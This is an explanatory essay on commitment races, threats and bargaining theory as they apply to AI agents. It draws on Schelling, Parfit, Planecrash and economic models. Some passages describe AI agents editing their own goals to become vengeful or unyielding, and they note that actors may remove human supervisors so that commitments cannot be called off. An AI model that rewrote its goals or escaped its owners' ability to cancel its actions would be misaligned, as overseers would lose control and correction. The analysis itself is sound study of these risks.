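# Commitment races and threats between AI agents: why an agent might make itself unyielding, and the case against it

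## Bargaining games and binding commitments

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself to a course of action before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It now interests mainly researchers who study how advanced AI systems might deal with one another.

Suppose that two AI agents, A and B, want the same resource and value it equally. Each is about to hand its affairs to a successor, and each can lock that successor into demanding 60% and accepting nothing less. Checking what the other side has done takes time, so both lock in their demands before finding out, perhaps because each fears that the other is about to do so. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can give way. The resource may be wasted or the two may end up in an open fight, and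 either outcome is worse for each side than accepting 40%. B would probably have settled for 40% if it had seen A's commitment before making its own.

### Utility, best responses and equilibrium

Game theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, because an agent facing uncertainty weights each outcome's utility by its probability. For example, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 5. Doubling all of A's utilities, or adding 7 to each, would not change A's choices, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether A values an outcome more than another agent does.

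A best response is the choice that gives an agent the most utility, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no agent gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may be bad for every agent, and many games have several equilibria.

In a bargaining game, the disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no deal. An agent that has made no binding commitment will refuse any deal that gives it less than its disagreement point, but it will accept a rather poor deal if its disagreement point is terrible.

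### The Ultimatum game

One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If she accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she rejects, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is $0 each. They play once. For simplicity, offers are in whole dollars and each player cares only about their own money.

Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. A responder who decides after seeing the offer will accept $1, because it is better than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. Other splits are also Nash equilibria. If the responder plans to reject anything under $5, the proposer's best response is to offer $5. The plan then costs the responder nothing, because she never has to reject an offer. The same reasoning supports a split in which she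 gets $9.

Game theorists usually discard these equilibria because they rest on a refusal that the responder would not want to carry out. If she were actually offered $4, she would give up $4 by refusing. A stricter standard, subgame perfection, requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Only splits that give the responder $1 or nothing meet this standard.

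This changes if the responder can bind herself beforehand. If she could not accept less than $9, and the proposer knew it, his best offer would be $9.

### Chicken

Two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

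If A is sure that B will go straight, A should swerve and get −1 instead of −100. If A is sure that B will swerve, A should go straight and get 5 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one where they go straight. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random and go straight with probability 5/104, a little under 5%, which makes swerving and going straight equally good for the other driver. Both then average about −0.05, and they crash roughly once in 430 meetings. A driver who thinks the other will go straight with probability above 5/104 should swerve.

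The drivers do better if they agree to toss a fair coin and have the loser swerve. Each then expects half of 5 plus half of −1, which is 2. Nobody has to enforce the result, because the loser gets −1 by swerving and −100 by driving straight. But both drivers have to agree to the toss first, and one who sees another way to get the 5 may not want to.

If both drivers in Chicken insist on the 5, each gets −100, a loss far larger than anything either could have won. Players who fail to agree in the Ultimatum game lose only the money they were dividing.

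### Strength from giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he got the idea as a graduate student from reviews of the founding book of game theory, without having read the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work.

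His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Even a slightly higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away. He no longer has to bluff, and the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The commitment works only if it binds. A buyer who merely announces a limit can change his mind, and the seller knows that. Even the bet may not hold. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

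The other side must also learn of the commitment in time to respond. In 1956, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When two people there bargain face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter and the oath takes effect at signing, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. The two AI successors face the same problem. A party known to be unreachable by post may have the advantage, since no letter can deter it from signing its own.

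The usual example of commitment in Chicken is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Once B sees this, B must choose between −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing, and so swerves. In *The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay about AI agents, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) warns that both drivers may throw out their wheels at once. Schelling explained the logic with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" to prevent an accident. A driver who commits leaves that chance to the other driver, so if both commit, neither can prevent the crash.

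*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "hard" commitment devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which penalize them. Discarding the wheel is a hard device, and the house bet is a soft one. A soft device works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that A keeps the wheel but promises to forfeit 50 if it swerves. If B is certain to go straight, A still prefers swerving, at −51, to crashing, at −100. The forfeit would have to exceed 99 for A to prefer crashing.

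A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the agent will keep it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, require only that others believe the agent will keep it, so a successful bluff would also count. Schelling's buyer meets the stricter standard, because he found it easiest to convince the seller by making his claim true.

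### Conditional and unconditional commitments

Driver A, who has no steering wheel, will go straight whatever B does, which makes the commitment unconditional. A commitment of this kind cannot induce the other player to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

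Dafoe and colleagues explain that A can get B to cooperate through a conditional commitment, in which A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. An unconditional commitment doesn't help A, because B gets 4 by defecting if A is bound to cooperate, and both get 1 if A is bound to defect. A conditional commitment requires more than throwing out a steering wheel does, since A must be able to observe B's choice, or the rule by which B will choose, and B must know A's rule.

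Dafoe and colleagues think agents rarely manage to make conditional commitments on their own, probably because they have to bind themselves to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Most examples in society may be contracts, which need everyone's consent. One exception they give is a compact among US states, in which each state commits to award its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

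"I will ship the goods if you pay" and "I will burn the warehouse unless you pay" are both conditional commitments. Only the second is a threat, but it is harder than it looks to say exactly why. Promises and threats can also reinforce each other. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware is more effective when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files after payment.

### How a software agent could commit

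People can sign contracts and stake their reputations, but they cannot simply decide to become incapable of relenting. Kokotajlo expects this to be much easier for an advanced AI, which could alter its own code. The ability has harmless uses. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a system that commits to erasing private information it has received, which no person can reliably do.

An agent might also act through a representative. Schelling noted that a negotiator gains strength by sending one whose instructions are hard to change, as long as the opponent can see that they are. An AI agent could deploy a subagent that has auditable written instructions and cannot receive new ones. Schelling also remarked that a person may feign a thirst for revenge to make a threat believable, but that this tactic comes most easily to people who are truly vengeful. An AI agent able to edit its own goals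 could make itself truly vengeful, and would then not want to back out.

Players can also commit themselves through code that other players can read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces this line of work to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". Two copies of that program cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else. This approach is brittle, because two programs that behave identically but differ by a single character will defect against each other. Later researchers instead used programs that try to prove facts about how the other will behave. Hammond and colleagues reported in early 2025 that mutual code-reading still had no practical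 application.

Other proposals enforce the commitment from outside the agent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let their owner adopt rules that cannot be revoked for a fixed period, and prove to others that the rules are in place. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a checker blocks every action unless the agent supplies a proof that the action complies with the contract, so nobody has to inspect the agent itself. The parties must still trust the checker, the software around it and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and they must have written the contract they meant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, but also cancellation periods for high-value deals. These periods protect an agent that has made a bad bargain,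 but they make its commitment less binding.

Verifying a commitment looks harder than making one, so an agent may be able to bind itself well before it can show anyone that it has. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions that the other side may be unable to inspect the code fully, and that somebody may modify it after the inspection. Hammond and colleagues add that an operator may claim to run one agent while running another. Even honest disclosure is less informative for systems built on neural networks, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way one reads a contract.

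An agent is not fully bound if its owner can call it off. Hammond and colleagues infer that actors who want credible commitments will have a reason to remove the human supervisor. Their example is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. It made retaliation more credible but left little chance of stopping a launch that began by mistake.

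## What makes a demand a threat

Many demands are harder to classify than the one backed by a threat to burn a warehouse, and anyone who advises agents never to give in to threats needs a definition that covers the harder cases too. Four cases show where the proposed definitions disagree.

- A bank tells a borrower who has stopped paying that it will repossess his house. He owes $200,000, and the bank would recover $150,000 by selling the house.
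- A state tells its citizens that it will jail anyone who evades taxes. Each prisoner costs it $40,000.
- Raiders tell a farmer with 100 sacks of wheat to hand over half or die. They could also kill him and take everything, but the fight would cost them the equivalent of 50 sacks, so they come out 50 sacks ahead either way.
- The responder in the Ultimatum game tells the proposer, before he makes his offer, that she will reject anything under $5.

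### Threats and warnings

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considers a speaker who says he will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if X would be "worse for you but not for me", and a threat if X would be worse for both.

The comparison has to be between doing X and not doing X, once you have failed to do Y. The bank would rather have its payments than the house. But once the payments have stopped, it can either repossess the house and get $150,000 or get nothing. Repossession then hurts only the borrower, so the bank has issued a warning. If we compared doing X with getting Y instead, nearly every conditional demand would be a threat, since people seldom demand things they don't want.

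A warning in this sense helps the listener, because the consequence would follow even if they never heard the warning. For example, a borrower who never opened the bank's letter would still lose the house.

Under Parfit's test, the raiders are also only giving a warning. If the farmer refuses, they can kill him and end up 50 sacks ahead, or ride away with nothing. Armed robbery can count as a warning because the test concerns what the speaker would lose by following through, not whether the demand is wrong.

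The responder, on the other hand, makes a threat. If the proposer offers $4, her refusal costs her $4 and him $6. In a similar example from Parfit, someone whose help is essential to a joint benefit refuses to co-operate unless he gets the largest share. Parfit presents this as a tempting use of a known disposition to carry out threats. He also mentions "defensive" threats, which protect the speaker from aggression, but his definition does not distinguish them from other threats.

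Whether the state is making a threat depends on which effects of jailing we count. Suppose that jailing one evader recovers nothing from him. Taken alone, jailing him leaves both sides worse off, which makes it a threat. But if letting him off would encourage others to evade, jailing him may save the state more than the $40,000 it costs, and the threat becomes a warning. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on when extortion works, allows for such effects on onlookers as part of the payoffs. This seems right, but it leads to the strange result that each citizen receives a warning even though the state gains from jailing people only because citizens in general fear jail. If jail deterred none of them, the state would spend $40,000 per prisoner for nothing. A test applied to one target at a time leaves out this dependence on how citizens respond as a group.

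Parfit's test also depends on the speaker's incentives when the time comes to act, and the speaker may have arranged those incentives beforehand. Schelling's house buyer, who values the house at $20,000, would give up a $2,000 gain by walking away from a price of $18,000. If the seller would have sold at that price, walking away hurts them both, so a vow to do it is a threat. But once the buyer has bet $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, buying at $18,000 would leave him with a $3,000 loss. Walking away is now better for him, so the same vow is a warning. An AI agent could likewise turn its threats of revenge into warnings by editing its goals so that it enjoyed revenge. The test would then count the agent as no longer threatening people because it had made itself more dangerous to them, which would be a strange result.

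### Acts that depend on the target's response

Another definition comes from discussions of *Planecrash*, a work of fiction co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes about AI risk and decision theory. Its hero comes from dath ilan, an invented society whose people refuse on principle to give in to threats. The story describes a threat as something you would make only "if you believed they'd respond". Readers have tried to make this more exact by defining a threat as an act that an agent chooses only because the other side disvalues it.

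Suppose one neighbour loves playing the trumpet at night and will stop for $50. Another hates the trumpet, but bought one after learning that you hate it too, and also asks $50 to stop. The noise and the price are the same, but only the second neighbour is making a threat, because they play only to get you to pay.

We can apply the definition by asking whether the agent would still act if the target did not mind, or whether it would still act if the target minded but would never change its behaviour. The two questions usually have the same answer, because nobody gives in to stop something they don't mind. The answers differ in cases of spite, where someone hurts an enemy because the enemy minds, but isn't trying to change what the enemy does. For demands, the second question is more useful.

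The bank would repossess the house even if doing so could not influence the borrower, so it makes no threat. The state does make one, since jailing evaders is worthwhile only if it changes what people do. In the story, dath ilan's government imposes only penalties it would have reason to impose even if they deterred nobody. Exiling a murderer, for example, protects everyone else.

The raiders would kill a farmer who could not hear them, so their demand isn't a threat by this definition either. Hearing it even helps him, because he can give up half his wheat and live.

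To cover agents that arrange their own incentives, the definition has to take into account whether the agent, or whoever built it, shaped its present preferences in order to get a response. The house buyer would not have made his bet if sellers never reacted to such bets, so his vow is still a threat after he has made it. The AI agent that made itself vengeful is still making a threat for the same reason.

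The plot of *Planecrash* depends on this point, according to a reader's summary. The gods of its fantasy world won't yield to anyone who threatens to destroy that world to gain an advantage. They will bargain only with someone who really would prefer destroying it to leaving it as it is, and they can verify that preference. The hero has it because many of the world's people go to a hell where they suffer forever. One god wants him to succeed but must not cause his success, because the other gods would then treat the hero as a pawn and his demands as that god's threat.

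Ordinary agents cannot check this so well. Suppose another band of raiders would lose the equivalent of 120 sacks if they killed the farmer. They would lose 20 sacks overall by killing him, so their demand is a threat. They will use the same words as the first band, so the farmer has to guess which band he has met. If he yields only to raiders who would really kill him, every band has a reason to seem willing to kill.

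### Worse than what?

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

In a different version of the story, Alice owns $9,500, Bob owns nothing, and a joint venture would earn them $10,500, of which Alice wants $1,500. If they agree, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If they don't, she still has $9,500 and he has nothing. The figures are the same as before, but Alice is now asking for a seventh of the profits of a business.

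The essay argues that, in general, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. We therefore can't tell the two apart from the payoffs of agreeing and failing to agree alone. We also need a baseline against which to measure whether Alice's proposal would harm Bob. Bob had $10,000 before Alice mentioned the button and nothing before she mentioned the venture.

Philosophers have argued over the right baseline since at least Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). Nozick asked whether the proposed act would leave the target worse off than the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared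 with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick tentatively suggested using the baseline the target prefers when the two differ, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with a "default option." In trade, both sides do better than the default. In extortion, one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless its demand is met. The essay calls the notion of a default vague and suggests, as one possible definition, that an agent's default is whatever it would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility.

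This definition fails badly for the raiders. Killing the farmer is one of their best options, so it may well be their default. If they asked for 51 sacks instead of 50, both sides would do better than under that default, and the definition would count the robbery as a positive-sum trade.

A moral baseline avoids this result. The farmer has a right to his life and his wheat, so the raiders are threatening him, however much they would gain by killing him. The bank has a contractual right to the house, so its demand is not a threat. Whether the state is making a threat depends on whether it has a right to the taxes, and a citizen who regards taxation as theft will regard jail as a threat. A moral baseline gives the answers most people want, but people can agree on those answers only if they already agree about who has a right to what, and two AI agents built by rival organizations might not.

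Some laws punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would by default walk past, the punishment is extortion by the essay's definition, yet most people accept such laws. The essay suggests that the relevant test may be whether a practice leaves the average agent better off than they would be without it. Jail for tax evaders could pass this test if the taxes pay for things that most people want. But someone whose interests are far from average gains little from this test and would have good reason to reject it.

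### The responder who rejects an unfair split

The responder's vow to reject anything under $5 is a threat by both Parfit's test and the question about behaviour. If the proposer were a machine that always offered $4, the responder would do best to take the money. She refuses only because real proposers may change their offers in response. She even looks like an extortionist if the default is pure self-interest, because she would then accept $4 and let the proposer keep $6.

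Her defenders use a different baseline, the outcome if she and the proposer had never met. The proposer would have had $0 then, and he has the same after her refusal, because there is no money to share without her consent. An arsonist, by contrast, leaves a warehouse owner worse off than if they had never met.

However, this defence would also cover a responder who insists on $9, since she too is only withholding her consent. Some readers of *Planecrash* therefore add a condition. They define a threat as an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational agents could get on average, and say that asking for half is not such an attempt. Waste alone cannot explain the difference between demanding $9 and demanding half, because a split of $9 and $1 wastes nothing either. The distinction rests entirely on fairness. Under this definition, "never give in to threats" comes close to meaning "never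 settle for less than your fair share", which leaves open what a fair share is.

Equal shares seem natural in the Ultimatum game because the players differ only in who makes the offer. A commenter on a review of *Planecrash* describes a silk merchant who meets a highwayman, possibly the first of several. They must agree on how to split the silk, and either can burn it all if they don't. This has the same form as the Ultimatum game, but a merchant who gives up half his silk each time has only an eighth left after three highwaymen. Another commenter thinks the merchant should burn all of it rather than hand over even 1%, unless the highwayman is selling real protection from other robbers. That advice makes sense only because the silk already belonged to the merchant. If they had found it together by the road, an even split would look reasonable and burning it would look mad.

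In a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, because it could easily behave like one. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. He says an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

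This handles the bank's case well, since a borrower who can't respond to its letter loses his house. In the Ultimatum game, it helps both players equally. A rock that accepts only $5 or more will get $5 from a proposer who understands it, and a rock that always offers $1 will keep $9 if the responder will take what she can get. Each player can regard the other's inflexibility as the threat and its own as the refusal to give in.

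Under Yudkowsky's own rule for the game, the responder accepts unfair offers with a certain probability. This is less harsh than always refusing, but the responder still sometimes gives up money to influence proposers, so the rule needs the same defence.

| | Parfit's test | Does the act pay only if it changes behaviour? | Measured against the target's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank** | Warning | No | Not a threat, if the contract is fair |
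| **State** | Threat if the case stands alone, warning if others would copy the evader | Yes | Depends on its right to the tax |
| **Raiders** | Warning | No | Threat |
| **Responder** | Threat | Yes | Depends on her right to half |

### When each side sees the other as the aggressor

Two agents may both resolve never to give in to threats and still behave differently, because they define threats differently. An agent that uses Parfit's definition will hand half the wheat to raiders who would really kill for it. It will also offer $1 to a responder who has vowed to reject it, and get nothing. An agent that judges threats by its rights will fight the raiders, and what it offers the responder depends on whether it thinks she has a right to half.

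Suppose agents A and B can earn 100 from a joint project. A thinks partners should share equally. B has done 70% of the work and thinks shares should follow effort. A announces that it will block any deal that gives it less than 50, and B announces the same for anything less than 70. By its own baseline, each is asking only for its fair share, while the other is using a threat to take an extra 20. If both stand firm, as their principle requires, the project fails even though neither has lied.

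The review of *Planecrash* gives the example of the Eisenhower administration, which in the 1950s threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. The reviewer asks what mathematics would have let the Americans present this as deterrence while the Soviets kept to a strict rule of ignoring threats. He suspects nobody has worked it out. A commenter objects that refusing a threat just means making sure the other side can't expect more than its fair share by acting as it does, and that each side can do this by its own idea of fairness. Both sides can follow this rule without agreeing on a definition, but it doesn't settle which of them was making the threat. The further apart their ideas of fairness are, the more they stand to lose by following it.

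Even "I will ignore all threats" is a threat by Parfit's test. Ignoring a threat that the other side then carries out is worse for both, and an agent announces the policy to change what others do. Parfit thought that people who could not deceive one another would probably do well to adopt this policy. The best argument for calling it something else again uses a baseline. Someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer takes nothing from him that he would have had without the blackmail.

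### Deterrence and punishment

To deter someone is to discourage an act by making its consequences unattractive. Both warnings and threats can do this. The bank's letter deters borrowers from missing payments, and the American doctrine was meant to deter an attack on West Berlin. The doctrine's purpose was deterrence, but it may still be a threat. People who contrast deterrence with threats usually mean that deterrence protects what one already has, whereas a threat is meant to get something new. This contrast works only where both sides agree about what each already has.

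Suppose Bob also gets a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500. Bob's policy is a threat in Parfit's sense, because pressing his button would hurt them both. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls it retaliation, since Bob acts only if Alice harms him first. The essay suggests that people accept retaliation more readily than extortion for the practical reason that extortion is bad for most agents, whereas the possibility of retaliation can keep them cooperating. But it cautions that others may be unable to distinguish an agent preparing to retaliate from one preparing to extort, since Alice and Bob look much alike until someone presses a button.

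Punishment comes after the offence, whether or not the agent gave notice. The agent may have reasons to punish that don't depend on anyone's response, as when dath ilan exiles a murderer. In other cases, the only benefit comes later. A man who spends more than a shirt is worth on catching the thief loses money on that shirt, but he may gain if later thieves hear about it and leave him alone.

A threat that always works never has to be carried out, so the absence of punishments doesn't show that nobody is making threats. Punishment can also happen without deterrence. If an agent keeps its rule secret until someone breaks it, the rule cannot have discouraged that offence, and punishing it still makes the agent worse off.

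## Why it can pay to make oneself unyielding

Suppose an agent can take a fair deal or bind itself to a larger demand. The fair deal is worth f. The demand is worth t if the other side yields and r if it refuses, where t is more than f and r is less. If the other side yields with probability p, the demand is worth pt + (1 − p)r on average. This beats the fair deal only if

p > (f − r) / (t − r).

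| Demand | t | f | r | Yielding must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$6 in the $10 Ultimatum game** | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5/6, about 83% |
| **$9 in the same game** | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5/9, about 56% |
| **Going straight in Chicken** | 5 | 2 | −100 | 102/105, about 97% |
| **The same, if a crash cost only 10** | 5 | 2 | −10 | 12/15, or 80% |

In the first row, a responder gives up an even split to insist on $6. She stands to gain $1 and to lose $5, so one refusal cancels the gains from five successes. In Chicken, the fair deal is the coin toss, which is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who commits to going straight stands to gain 3 and to lose 102, so one crash cancels the gains from 34 successes. An agent can therefore be wrong about the other side fairly often if failure does little damage, but it has to be nearly certain if failure would be ruinous.

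The $9 demand has a lower threshold than the $6 demand because it gains more if the proposer accepts it. But it leaves the proposer only $1, so he is more likely to refuse. The formula compares a given demand with the fair deal, but finding the best demand also requires knowing how p falls as the demand rises.

The fair deal may not be available either, in which case f is whatever the agent would have got without committing. A responder who expects an offer of $1 gains on average by committing to a $6 demand if it has more than a one-in-six chance of working. Commitment is therefore most tempting to those who expect to do badly without it. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a model in which two players choose how tough to be and toughness always risks a breakdown. The player with the larger share loses more from a breakdown, and the only equilibrium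 is an even split.

A commitment also changes p. If driver B sees that A has no steering wheel, believes it and cares only about its own payoff, B will swerve, so p is 1 and exceeds every threshold in the table. This is the basic argument for being unyielding, and it works however terrible the crash would be, because the crash never happens. But it assumes that A's commitment holds, that B hasn't made one too, and that B sees A's and responds sensibly. Economists have studied what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

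### Commitments that may not hold

Schelling's house buyer might be able to get out of his bet at a price. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Crawford (1982) studied commitments of this kind. Two players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player learns how much she would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Both then decide simultaneously whether to stick to their demands. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that disagreement can occur, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it when backing down is unlikely to mean a large loss.

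Weak commitments can make deadlock harder to rule out, as a simplified case shows. Two players share 100. Each has a probability h of finding that she cannot back down, and otherwise she can back down without loss. Both intend to ask for 50. If A asks for 60 instead, she gains 10 when she is stuck and B is not, and loses 50 when both are stuck. We assume she still gets 50 in all other cases. She therefore does better on average by asking for 60 if 10(1 − h) is greater than 50h, that is, if h is below 1/6. This matches the earlier threshold for the $6 demand, since B must be able to back down with probability above 5/6. B can reason the same way, so both ask for too much, and with probability h² neither can back down.

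Dutta changed one assumption, so that both players' costs become public once their demands clash. Disagreement is then no longer inevitable, and it cannot occur if the costs are strongly correlated. In another model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta made the strength of a commitment depend on the demands themselves. A modest demand weakens the opponent's commitment because she still gains something by backing down, whereas a greedy one leaves her so little to gain that she may as well hold out.

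Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a bleaker result. In their model, each negotiator can try to commit before the talks, which slightly lowers their payoff, or wait and stay flexible. Each attempt succeeds with some probability q below 1. Once the players rule out strategies that are clearly worse than others, the only remaining outcome is that both try to commit to getting the whole prize, and conflict follows with probability q².

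Suppose the prize is 100, q is 90%, and two flexible negotiators would split the prize evenly. Ignore the small cost of trying. If A tries to take everything and B waits, B gets 50 when A's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. If B tries too, it gets 100 when only its own attempt succeeds and 50 when both fail, for an average of 9.5. If A waits, B averages 95 by trying and 50 by waiting. B therefore does better by trying whatever A does, and the same holds for A. So both try, 81% of their negotiations end in conflict, and each averages 9.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both waited.

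The result changes if commitments never fail. B then gets nothing from a committed A whether or not B commits, so B would rather save the small cost of trying. In two of the three remaining outcomes, one side commits and takes everything. In the third, both choose at random and conflict is very likely. In the example, if trying costs 1, each side tries 98% of the time and conflict follows about 96% of the time. In an earlier working paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded that the only viable alternative to costly conflict was for one party to have strong authority over the other.

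A negotiator who commits alone does very well in this model, but the other side can try to commit too. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* attributes the resulting clash to two assumptions, that negotiators can commit only before the talks begin and that their attempts may fail. When commitments instead wear off at random and negotiators can renew them, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), they end up in a war of attrition, where each side holds out hoping the other will give way first.

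### Imitating the stubborn

In Abreu and Gul's model in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), ordinary bargainers can gain by pretending to be committed. A small fraction of bargainers are stubborn by nature, so they always demand the same share and accept nothing less. Ordinary bargainers can make the same demands, and at first nobody can tell them from the stubborn ones.

An ordinary bargainer who softens her demand reveals that she isn't stubborn. Abreu and Gul prove that, when both sides can make offers frequently, revealing this amounts to giving in completely. Her opponent might still be stubborn, so she doesn't gain by waiting for him to soften. Each side therefore either keeps pretending to be stubborn or concedes, and they too fight a war of attrition.

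Suppose two bargainers are dividing a prize worth 100. Each demands 60, the prize loses 1% of its value each day, and one bargainer in 100 is stubborn and never concedes. A bargainer who concedes now gets 40. If she waits a day, she loses 0.4, but she gains 20 if the other side concedes. She is willing to wait only if the chance that the other side concedes is at least 2% a day. In equilibrium it is exactly 2%, so she is indifferent between waiting and conceding. After about 230 days, every ordinary bargainer has conceded, so anyone still holding out is stubborn. On average, an ordinary bargainer does no better than if she had conceded on the first day, and the two sides together lose at least a fifth of the prize to delay.

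Suppose that A has a 10% chance of being stubborn, while B's chance is still 1%. According to the equations, B then gives in immediately with probability 90%. An ordinary A can expect about 58 instead of 40, even though A has not committed to anything and B knows that A is probably bluffing.

In this model, a bargainer benefits from being suspected of stubbornness rather than from being stubborn. The truly stubborn bargainer does slightly worse than her imitators, because she keeps refusing even when she should know that the other side will never concede. Demanding more also weakens a bargainer's position in the war of attrition.

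As stubborn bargainers become very rare on both sides, the delays disappear. In that case, if stubborn bargainers make a wide enough range of demands, each side's share depends only on how patient the two sides are. For example, if each day of delay lowers the prize's value by 1% for one bargainer and 2% for the other, the first gets two thirds of the prize.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory by adding stubborn bargainers to the game. Subjects imitated the stubborn bargainers, in broad agreement with the theory.

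### What people do when they can commit

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave 288 students a variant of the Ultimatum game with €12 to share. If the two players failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum share, which the computer then showed to the proposer. A proposer who cared only about money would accept €2, so the responder should have demanded €10.

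Responders who could commit earned about €1.24 more per round than those who could not. But they demanded only about €6.40 on average, and none of them demanded €10. When only the responder could commit, proposers earned about as much as responders, and agreements became more common than in the ordinary game. When both players could commit at once, they learned to ask for half each, and deadlocks at the commitment stage almost disappeared.

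The experiment supports Schelling's claim that binding oneself can win concessions, but not the prediction that the committed side takes nearly everything. Chlaß and Miettinen think the other player may respond more generously to a modest commitment because it seems kinder and leaves him a fairer set of choices. A greedy responder also runs a risk that the standard theory leaves out. If she demands €10, the proposer gets no more from agreeing than from disagreeing, so he can punish her without losing any money. But the students' commitments never failed, so the experiment does not test the deadlock that Ellingsen and Miettinen predict when commitments are unreliable.

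People also leave themselves a way out when they don't have to. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose both a minimum offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make the commitment fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

### Changing one's own goals

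An AI agent could make itself unyielding by changing what it wants, so that it would prefer not to back down. It might then need no penalty or third party to enforce its commitments. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a capable AI might change its goals in this way to bargain, make promises and threats, and resist blackmail more effectively.

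We would normally expect an agent to protect its goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, and will usually decide to keep the old one. Miller and colleagues describe an exception that follows from the same reasoning. If other agents would treat the AI better once it had changed its goals, the change might produce more paperclips.

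They give three conditions that should cover most such cases. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function if it adopts the new one. It must care how other agents will act towards it, so an AI far more powerful than any other agent would have little reason to change. Its utility function must also be at least partly observable, because other agents cannot respond to a change they cannot detect.

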